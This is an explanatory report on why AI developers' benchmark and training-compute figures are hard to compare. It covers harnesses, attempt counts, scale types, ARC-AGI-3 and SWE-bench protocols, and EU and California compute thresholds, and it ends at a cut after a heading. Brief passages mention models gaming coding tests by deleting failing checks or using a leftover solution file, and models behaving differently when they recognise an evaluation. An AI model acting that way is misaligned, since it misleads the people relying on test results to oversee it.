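# Common measurement standards for comparing AI capability claims before deployment

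## What would make two developers' capability claims comparable?

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes capability claims, which are figures about what the model can do, such as the share of programming problems it solves or its marks on a science exam. Buyers, journalists and regulators compare these claims, although companies often test in different ways. Kevin Roose, a journalist at The New York Times, complained in 2024 of "apples-to-oranges comparisons". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, quote him in arguing that AI evaluation is the kind of measurement problem social scientists deal with. One possible remedy is a measurement standard, which is an agreed rule that fixes a unit, a test procedure, a reporting format or a threshold. Governments or industry bodies could require such a standard before a model reaches customers.

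Suppose that one developer announces that model A scores 84% on a coding test, and a rival announces that model B scores 81%. The figures are invented, and both can be honest. Before anyone calls A the better programmer, they need to know:

- which tasks each model attempted, and whether the tasks were the same;
- what software, instructions and number of attempts each model had;
- how much work each developer put into getting a good result;
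- who or what marked the answers, and by which rule;
- how far the figures would move if someone ran the test again;
- whether the tasks stand for the programming work that the reader cares about.

A model is the trained system, a very large set of numbers that turns text or other input into output. It cannot open a file or run a program on its own, so testers place it inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and the rule for scoring them. A protocol is the full test procedure, including the benchmark, prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts.

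Attempts alone can reverse the order of A and B. Say that A has a 60% chance of solving any task in a single try, and that its developer counts a task as solved if either of two tries succeeds. The chance that both tries fail is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so A scores 84%. If B earned its 81% with one try per task, B is much the stronger programmer. (With real tasks the second try usually helps less, because a model that fails a hard task once tends to fail it again.)

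Developers also differ in elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools or settings to bring out an ability that a model already has. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, a guide for outside testers from a body of nine countries and the European Union, recommends that graders and marking criteria always match, since differences between graders would otherwise affect the comparison. Prompts and settings need to match only for some purposes. A prompt that suits A and confuses B lowers B's score for a reason unrelated to programming, so a tester who wants to know the most that each model can do should fit the prompts to each. The guide also recommends that testers tune on one part of the tasks, typically 70 to 80%, and report results only from a separate part that they have not looked at while tuning. If A's developer tuned on the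 tasks behind the 84%, some of that score reflects practice on those tasks.

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree. A language model's score varies from run to run, and the choice of tasks adds further variation. If each developer drew 500 tasks at random from the same large pool, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be √(0.84 × 0.16/500 + 0.81 × 0.19/500), or about 2.4 percentage points. A 95% interval for A's lead would run from roughly −1.7 to +7.7 points, so B could be ahead. With 5,000 tasks each, the interval would narrow to between 1.5 and 4.5 points, and A's lead would look real.

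Even a perfectly repeatable score can measure the wrong thing. The construct is the ability a test is meant to measure, and validity is the degree to which evidence supports how people interpret the score. A model can pass a coding test by deleting the checks its program fails, or by finding a solution file left on the machine; the International Network's guide lists both. Benchmark developers often leave the construct vague. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that many benchmark papers describe the construct in no more than a couple of sentences.

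*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) treats every evaluation as a sentence with four blanks: the amount, the concept, the instances and the population from which the instances come. For model A, these might be the average pass rate, skill at repairing faults, 500 tasks, and the open-source projects that supplied them. If model B's developer fills in the first three blanks identically but takes its tasks from first-year university exercises, a reader can see that the two claims differ in their population.

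### What a standard can fix

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes two meanings of "standard": an abstract rule, such as the definition of the metre, and the concrete object or procedure that embodies it, such as the metal bar that served as the standard metre until 1960. Proposals for AI standards also concern what developers must disclose and what level of capability should trigger action.

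| What the standard fixes | In the coding example | What a reader can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Both developers state the share of tasks solved | Two quantities of the same kind, though the test conditions may differ |
| Protocol | Both use the same tasks, harness, attempts and scoring | The order of the two models on that test, under those conditions |
| Report | Each developer keeps its own procedure and discloses it in a common format | The two procedures, and so whether the figures belong side by side |
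| Threshold | A line at 80%, above which extra safeguards apply | Each model with the line |

A and B are both percentages, but sharing a unit does almost nothing to make them comparable. A common protocol does much more, but it ties the result to one test. A common report wouldn't change the scores, but it would have included A's second attempt. Both claims exceed the 80% threshold, so they get the same result under it.

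Whether a model meets a threshold also depends on the other rules. Model A is above the 80% line with two tries but scores only 60% with one, so a regulator who fixes only the threshold lets each developer choose which side of it to be on by choosing the number of tries. Setting the threshold at 80% is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no unit or protocol can settle. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework gives no guidance on what decisions a measurement should inform.

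### Why a ranking does not license "twice as capable"

A claim that one model is "twice as capable" as another makes sense only on certain kinds of measurement scale. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information. He was writing after a British committee had spent seven years debating whether human sensation could be measured and had failed to agree.

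An ordinal scale conveys only order. Geologists rank the hardness of minerals from 1 to 10, but any other rising series of numbers would work as well, so the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. On the Celsius scale, 60 is twice 30, but in Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 140 and 86, and the ratio is no longer two. A ratio scale has a true zero, so its units can be converted only by multiplying by a constant, as from inches to centimetres. In kelvin, the same two temperatures are about 333 and 303, so the hotter is about 10% higher.

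A percentage on a coding test is a ratio scale if it counts solved tasks, but it becomes misleading when people read it as an amount of ability. Suppose model C solves 80 tasks out of 100 and model D solves 40, so C has solved twice as many. If 100 easy tasks that both models solve are added, the scores become 90% and 70%, and C's advantage shrinks to a factor of 1.3, although neither model has changed. On the original test, D also fails three times as often as C. C ranks above D in each of these comparisons, but whether C looks "twice as capable" depends on how many easy tasks the test includes.

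Statistical models from educational testing get further than raw percentages. In the Rasch model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one of the simplest, the logarithm of the odds of success on a task equals the ability of the test-taker minus the difficulty of the task:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

If every task in the invented coding test had a difficulty of 0, A's ability would be ln(0.84/0.16) = 1.66 and B's would be 1.45. The difference of 0.21 means that A's odds of solving any given task are 1.23 times B's. The ratio of 1.66 to 1.45 is meaningless, because adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change the ratio but none of the predictions. The abilities are therefore on an interval scale at best, and only if the statistical model fits the data.

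*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) reports an empirical check, outside its main research question, on whether its measure of ability could be a ratio scale. Its difficulty estimates depend on a reference model. On a ratio scale, changing the reference model should only multiply the abilities of the twelve language models under test by a constant, as converting from kelvin to rankine does to temperatures. A high correlation between the abilities estimated with two reference models would not be enough to show this, since adding a constant to one set leaves the correlation unchanged.

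Researchers disagree about how strictly to enforce these distinctions. Stevens himself allowed that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal nor Interval* argues that the line between ordinal and interval scales is too blunt to guide practice. But *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as if their steps were equal, which can invert the estimated effects regardless of sample size. The arguments for leniency apply to averages and differences but not to ratios, so a standard for capability claims could reasonably allow "A scored higher than B" and forbid "A is twice as capable" until someone demonstrates that the scale has a true zero.

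### What thermometers suggest, and where the comparison breaks down

The history of temperature suggests that a common scale for AI capability would not be premature, even though no settled theory of machine ability exists. In 1693, Edmond Halley found that makers graduated thermometers only by "Standards kept by each particular Workman", according to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 history of the same name. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) describes AI testing at a similar stage, in which the people who study language models also build the instruments that measure them.

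Investigators first needed fixed points, which were hard to establish. Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable* recounts that in 1776 the best thermometers still differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on the boiling point of water. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water and then heated it to 112.2°C before it boiled. Steam at standard atmospheric pressure proved steadier than boiling water, but it needed what the table above calls a protocol: the experimenter had to use a suitable vessel and keep the thermometer out of the liquid.

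Thermometers calibrated at the same fixed points still disagreed at temperatures between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one with alcohol read 44 and one with water read 26, though all three matched at 0 and 100. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, an investigator would already need to know the true temperature. The French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this circularity by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another, which he called comparability. NYU's notes reproduce his 1847 results. When an air thermometer read 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 360.5 and 354.0. Two air thermometers, with air at different densities, stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault chose air without relying on any theory of heat.

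Chang calls the longer process epistemic iteration, in which investigators start from an imperfect standard and use it to build a better one. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, derived an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines, but putting it into practice still required gas thermometers.

A benchmark could be tested the way Regnault tested thermometers. Its designers could write two sets of coding tasks to the same design, or run one set in two harnesses that should make no difference, and check whether the scores agree. If they don't, the designers can reject the benchmark as a common instrument without needing a theory of intelligence.

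Passing this consistency test would prove less than failing it. Regnault also compared air thermometers with ones using another gas and found a gap of almost 3 degrees at about 320°C. When two types of thermometer were each consistent but disagreed with each other, his method could not determine which was right. Benchmarks of different designs could easily disagree in the same way. Measurements can also agree when the scale is faulty. *Rating the Raters* (2026) examined language models as graders and found high agreement on most items, even where the steps of the rating scale were out of order. On the item "Violence", agreement reached 0.758 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Two coding tests can likewise agree because a model's training data included both sets of tasks.

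Regnault's criterion assumes that an object has one temperature in a given situation, but a model has no single score in that sense. Model A's scores of 60% with one try and 84% with two are both correct, so the conditions have to be part of the quantity being measured. Unlike water in a flask, a model may also behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. Some concepts may also have no fixed meaning. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* argues this about quality of life, which it contrasts with temperature, and "coding ability" could resemble either one. The parallel with temperature is strongest for narrow tests with stated conditions and weakest for a general quantity of intelligence.

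### Why the figure has to exist before release

Regnault's tables came 154 years after Halley's complaint, but a figure can inform a decision to release a model only if someone produces it before the decision is made. The public cannot query the model before release, so an outsider who wants to test it needs the developer's permission, working access and enough time. Without these, the developer's own figure is the only one available. After release, a university or a rival can run A and B under one protocol and discover the extra attempt, but customers already have the model. The developer's staff may have started using it before release, so a figure produced in time for the release may still be too late for internal use.

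A standards body can settle the unit, the reporting format, the threshold and most of the protocol before the model exists. The International Network also recommends preregistration, in which testers write and approve their experiments, and even drafts of the report, before they receive the model. Elicitation has to wait for the model. An outside team with a few days of access will probably draw out less than the engineers who built it, so their scores can differ even if neither team makes a mistake. Under the guide, testers should also record the model's version. If A's developer continues training after the test, the 84% applies to an earlier version than the one on sale.

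## Why do published scores fail to line up, and would identical test conditions fix it?

The differences between the invented models A and B also appear in real launch announcements, even when developers cite the same benchmark. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, to present new models. In each task, the model receives an open-source project's code and a written description of a fault. It changes the code, and tests it has not seen check the repair. According to SWE-bench, human annotators reviewed every task to make sure a solver had enough information. The benchmark set the tasks and the tests, but each developer still chose the harness, the number of attempts and, in practice, how many of the 500 tasks to run.

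### One coding benchmark, several protocols

OpenAI tested o3-mini on 477 of the 500 tasks. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the document of test results released with the model in 2025, explains that the company had validated these 477 on its own infrastructure, and OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* repeats the figure. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests, OpenAI used 477 again for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and all 500 for later models. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, typically because a test needs network access or two pieces of software conflict.

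Suppose a model solves 400 of the 477 tasks, or 83.9%. Its score on the full set of 500 would be 80.0% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 84.6% if it solved them all, so a rival that scores 82% on the full set could be ahead or behind. The true figure is probably nearer the top of this range, because developers dropped the 23 tasks over technical faults and a model may well solve them about as often as the rest.

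Sampling error is similar in size. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points, if the tasks are independent samples from a larger pool. Many of the tasks come from the same few projects, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Averaging over repeated trials removes only part of this error. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, single-run scores would have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and averaging 25 runs would cut that to about 0.4. If the model instead solved the same 400 tasks every time, every run would score 80.0% and averaging more runs would change nothing, but a different set of 500 tasks could still give a different score. Real models fall between these extremes.

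Anthropic changed several parts of its test protocol from one model to the next. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a command line, a file editor and a planning tool, then dropped the planning tool for Claude 4. It averaged 5 trials for Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 for Opus 4.6, and for Opus 4.6 it also switched on reasoning, the working text that a model generates before it answers. For Opus 4.7 it returned to 5 trials, with reasoning at the maximum setting. More trials make an average steadier without pushing it up or down, but tools and reasoning can raise the score, so readers can't tell how much of a newer model's higher score came from the model itself.

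The o3-mini system card shows how much a harness can affect a score. o3-mini scored 39% with Agentless, a publicly available harness, and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools for editing files and debugging. The older o1 model scored 48% with Agentless, so the choice of harness for o3-mini determined whether it ranked above or below o1. OpenAI notes that the two o3-mini runs used slightly different versions of the model, which may explain some of the 22-point difference.

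The scoring also differed between those two runs. With Agentless, o3-mini had five tries at each task, and OpenAI averaged only over the tries that produced a non-empty change to the code. If one try out of five produced a working repair and the other four produced nothing, the task would count as 100% solved instead of 20%. With the internal tools, OpenAI averaged over four tries. Both results carry the label "pass@1", the usual name for the success rate in a single attempt. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says the company has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because of faulty tasks, but developers using the replacement benchmarks still have to choose the harness, the number of attempts and the averaging method.

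### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A test with hidden tasks and an independent examiner removes some of this freedom. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical paper, defines the score for each completed level as the human baseline's number of actions divided by the model's, squared. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. A total of 60% therefore measures efficiency and does not mean that the model won 60% of the games.

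When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By late July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. OpenAI found its model's result puzzling and examined the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

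OpenAI then switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises old parts of a conversation instead of deleting them. On the public practice games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens (the chunks of text by which companies bill a model's work).

When GPT-6 Astra appeared in September 2026, the ARC Prize foundation tested it with two harnesses on games that the foundation keeps off the internet. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The model, games and scoring formula were the same. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies.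 The Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's developer designed, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

ARC Prize uses the 62.7% to compare Astra with other companies' models under one minimal interface, and the 99.9% to show how well Astra plays with OpenAI's memory features switched on, as a customer could use them. The two scores also come from different reasoning settings, "max" for the lower and "high" for the higher. At "max" in both setups, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%, so memory handling accounts for nearly the whole gap.

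### How much a bigger budget changes the score

Developers let users choose how much a model reasons before each answer, and the foundation ran Astra at six of these settings in each harness.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
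| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Raising reasoning effort from "low" to "max" added 45 points with the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter. The size of the effect depends on how the harness handles memory, so no fixed correction could convert a low-effort score into a high-effort one. Astra also scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

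More reasoning per turn usually costs more, but here the "max" runs were the cheapest in both harnesses, probably because a model that understands a game finishes it in fewer turns. A standard that limits "effort" would therefore constrain Astra differently from one that limits spending.

Small differences within the table deserve little weight. ARC Prize publishes a single run for each setting rather than an average, so the 99.9% score may not reflect better performance than the 98.4% beside it. Its testing policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, which all twelve Astra runs exceeded. OpenAI's launch page reports the highest score at any effort level, and picking the best of several noisy runs tends to overstate a model's performance slightly.

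On an older test, extra computation gave steadier but much more expensive gains. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of non-interactive grid puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports a score of 75.7% within the $10,000 limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The 11.8-point gain works out to about 1.6 points per doubling of computation. OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April, so neither score applied to the model that customers received.

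Extra attempts are another form of budget. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes results on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 96% within four. It gained far less because it tended to fail the same tasks repeatedly, so the formula used earlier for model A cannot convert a four-attempt score into a one-attempt score.

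The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. The International Network's guide for outside testers warns that these companies may serve the same model with different context lengths (the amount of text it can take in at once) or in a compressed form that stores its numbers less precisely. These differences can materially change what the model can do, so the guide advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy.

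### What the measurement network's rule settles

Under the rule from the network's July 2026 guide, marking should always match, while prompts and settings may vary with the purpose of the test.

Astra's two scores meet this rule, since the foundation scored both with one formula and labelled the difference in harness. OpenAI's 39% and 61% for o3-mini are harder to compare, because the treatment of empty answers changed along with the tools. The guide lists how testers combine several attempts among the choices that affect what a test measures, and recommends documenting it.

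The rule helps less in choosing a harness. The guide leaves tests of agents, models that take many actions in sequence, largely to other documents, although it says that many of its practices apply to such tests too. It also says that a test should reflect real use as far as practical and stay affordable, and these aims can conflict with comparability. The guide builds on a draft by NIST, the US standards institute, whose notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge".

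If the right conditions depend on the purpose, someone has to state the purpose before the results are known. Otherwise a developer can choose whichever purpose suits its figures. On the launch page for Astra, OpenAI used a generic harness "for a fair comparison" when it measured how often models from different companies cause misaligned outcomes, but it used its own settings for Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result. Each choice is defensible, but the page gives no general rule for choosing between them.

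### The argument for identical conditions

If two models run in the same harness with the same prompt, a difference in their scores is easier to attribute to the models. But a harness built for a particular test can contain part of the solution. To check this, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tested them on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such harness engineering does not carry over to unfamiliar games, and that the official ranking should give every model the same short prompt and no tools.

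This is good evidence against harnesses built for one test, but it does not easily apply to general memory settings. OpenAI did not design retained reasoning for these games, and Astra's gain appeared at all six effort settings on games the foundation keeps private. François Chollet, the foundation's co-founder, made the same distinction in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark while accepting general settings available to all users of a company's service.

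Identical software can also put some models at a disadvantage. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes the reasoning tests them under conditions they weren't trained for. A rival model trained differently might be affected less. According to The Decoder, the main disagreement is over whether the foundation connected to OpenAI's models through an older method that lacked features already present in Anthropic's. Chollet acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered it acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

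An outside tester also cannot be sure that the conditions are the same, because an identical harness controls only what happens on the tester's side of the connection. The models run on their developers' servers, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that they could be using tools there that the tester cannot see.

### The argument for testing each model at its best

A buyer will use a model with its memory features on, so a score measured without them can mislead the buyer about the product. Any customer could have switched on the two settings that nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games.

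The argument is stronger where a threshold triggers safeguards. If a rule required extra precautions for any model that scores 80% or more on a test of dangerous ability, a model with a gap like Astra's would fall well below the threshold in a minimal harness and far above it with its developer's settings. A malicious user would choose the better settings, so the score that matters is the highest one a capable user could reach. A test under uniform but unsuitable conditions could lead a regulator to waive precautions that the model needs.

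Nobody knows when a test has shown the best a model can do. Anthropic noted in an early post on SWE-bench that startups and open-source developers had greatly improved results by optimising the software around the same model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, whose official result was 30.2%. The Strands harness lets the model write and run programs and search a log of earlier moves. It also builds on PRO-LONG, a research harness already applied to ARC-AGI-3 by its designers, and Strands mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set. The claim therefore can't be compared directly with Astra's 99.9%, but it suggests that the official score was far below what Opus 5 could achieve.

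Testing each model with maximum effort can also hide the difference a buyer wants to see. If Opus 5 and Astra both reach almost 100% with enough help, the test no longer separates them, even though they differ by 32.5 points on the Standard harness. The effort can also be unequal. A developer knows its own model best and has little reason to spend weeks finding the ideal settings for a competitor's, so it can easily end up comparing its own model at its best with the competitor's at default settings.

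### Whether reporting both figures is enough

Publishing one score under common conditions and another with each model's preferred settings seems to answer both arguments. The foundation has adopted this policy and labels every result with its harness. The SWE-bench maintainers similarly publish one ranking open to any coding system and another, "Bash Only", for comparing the models themselves.

Astra's launch was a fair test of the idea because both scores were public on the first day. OpenAI's results table lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote to Astra's score describes the use of OpenAI's harness and two changed settings, but not the use of the Standard harness for the other two scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, and admits that TNW's own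 launch coverage repeated it without the caveat.

On the Standard harness, Astra led Sol by 54.9 points instead of 92.1, and Opus 5 by 32.5 instead of 69.7. Astra came first either way, so the mixed row exaggerated its lead without changing the order. If the scores had been closer, the mixed row could have changed the order too.

In July, The Decoder compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the models had used different harnesses, and Sol had played the public games while Opus 5 had played the hidden ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. There is no reliable way to convert between such scores, and the foundation's documents contradict each other on which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as materially easier, while the ARC Prize testing policy describes them as harder than the hidden set used for ranking.

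Labels also need to stay accurate when developers revise published scores. According to TNW, Fortune magazine compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. One of Sol's cybersecurity scores rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher number came from a reasoning level that OpenAI does not sell. The changes did not all favour Astra, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points. An executive at Snorkel AI, a data company, suggested that developers say what has changed whenever they revise a published score.

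Reporting both costs more, though less than it first appears. At listed prices, the twelve Astra runs cost about $358,500 for one model on one benchmark, which few outside testers could afford to repeat for every release. One run in each harness at the "max" setting would have cost about $43,400 and shown nearly the same gap. However, setting names are a poor basis for matching tests across companies, because one developer's "high" may use less computation than another's. Reporting the tokens used and the cost gives readers a firmer comparison.

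The worst confusion came from how OpenAI and the press combined the figures. A reporting rule could address that by requiring every figure in a row to share a task set, scoring method and harness condition, with a blank wherever a developer has no matching result. OpenAI's table would then have had one row with 62.7%, 7.8% and 30.2%, and a second with 99.9% for Astra and two empty cells.

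## Can training compute serve as the common unit?

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, does not depend on the harness, the prompt or the number of attempts, as a benchmark score does. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. Large models need so many that developers state totals in powers of ten, such as 10²⁵. Compute also has a true zero, so "twice as much compute" has a literal meaning that "twice as capable" lacks. Lawmakers in the European Union and California already use training compute to decide which models need closer attention.

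### Two ways to count one training run

The architecture method works from the model's design. In training, a model reads text as tokens and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. If P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the training compute C is roughly:

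C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The hardware method works from the machines. It multiplies the number of chips (N), the running time in seconds (L), each chip's peak speed (H) and utilisation (U), the share of the peak that the chips actually reach:

C = N × L × H × U

If the same model trains on 5,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and running at 40% utilisation, the chips together perform 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that rate, 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 4.5 million seconds, or about 52 days.

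The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for companies covered by the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, include both formulas and apply them to eight real but unnamed models. These examples show where errors can enter. Model B, an image generator, was trained for 200,000 chip-hours. The Commission assumed 50% utilisation and estimated about 10²³ FLOP. At 40%, the total would be 8.6 × 10²² FLOP.

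The architecture method does not require guessing at utilisation, but its factor of 6 applies only to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters in the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times too much.

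### What the European Commission counts

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks, has "high impact capabilities" when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Act classifies such a model as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

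The hypothetical training run uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. Suppose its developer then adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. If the rule counts all of the added compute, the total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and crosses the threshold.

Much of that work may go into answers the developer discards. For example, the model might generate ten answers of equal length for every one it trains on. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the ten answers require 20 operations per parameter for each token kept, and training on the kept answer takes another 6. The nine discarded answers account for 18 of the 26 operations, or about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Without them, the run totals 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold.

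The Commission counts the compute used to generate discarded answers when the resulting data are not public. In its own example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. This broad count applies only when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so the same run can have two correct totals under one document.

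The Commission's general rule for the 10²⁵ threshold is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with these examples:

| Activity | In the cumulative count? |
|---|---|
| Initial training and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the new model reuses or merges | Yes |
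| Training a larger "parent" model that the new model learns to imitate | No |
| Training a separate reward model that marks answers | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

Some of these boundaries are unclear. The exclusions cover training a reward model but don't mention running one, which can take substantial compute when the model scores millions of answers. The Commission says an exhaustive list isn't feasible because methods change quickly.

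Developers may use any estimation method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. If a developer reports 9 × 10²⁴, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵, the model could be on either side of the legal threshold of 10²⁵. The tolerance makes sense for estimates made before training ends, but it means the threshold is much more precise than the estimates used to apply it.

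A lower threshold helps decide whether a model is "general-purpose". The Commission set it at 10²³ FLOP, combined with a test of what kinds of output the model can produce. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the Commission first proposed 10²² and raised the figure after a public consultation. It also quotes the Commission's admission that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

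### California's higher line, and the pressure to move Europe's

California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The invented model, at 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, would trigger the EU presumption but reach only 11% of California's threshold. The same 5,000 chips would need about 579 days to reach 10²⁶.

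California's count also differs in scope. The statute covers integer as well as floating-point operations, and it adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original training run. It has no equivalent of the Commission's detailed list for synthetic data or distillation, so a developer could reasonably arrive at different totals for the same model under California and EU rules. An analysis for the California Legislature quotes the bill's sponsor as saying that the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope as technology developed. Lawmakers dropped that power from the final version, and the state's Department of Technology is instead to recommend updates each year, starting in 2027.

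In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold on its own through a delegated act, and the AI Act requires it to do so when algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware make a change necessary. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10²⁵ within months.

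The 10²⁵ presumption appears to have survived the changes made to the Act so far in 2026. The main revision, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends Articles 50 and 56 but not Article 51, which contains the threshold. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated on 21 October 2026, identifies the omnibus as the law that amended the Act.

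### The case for compute

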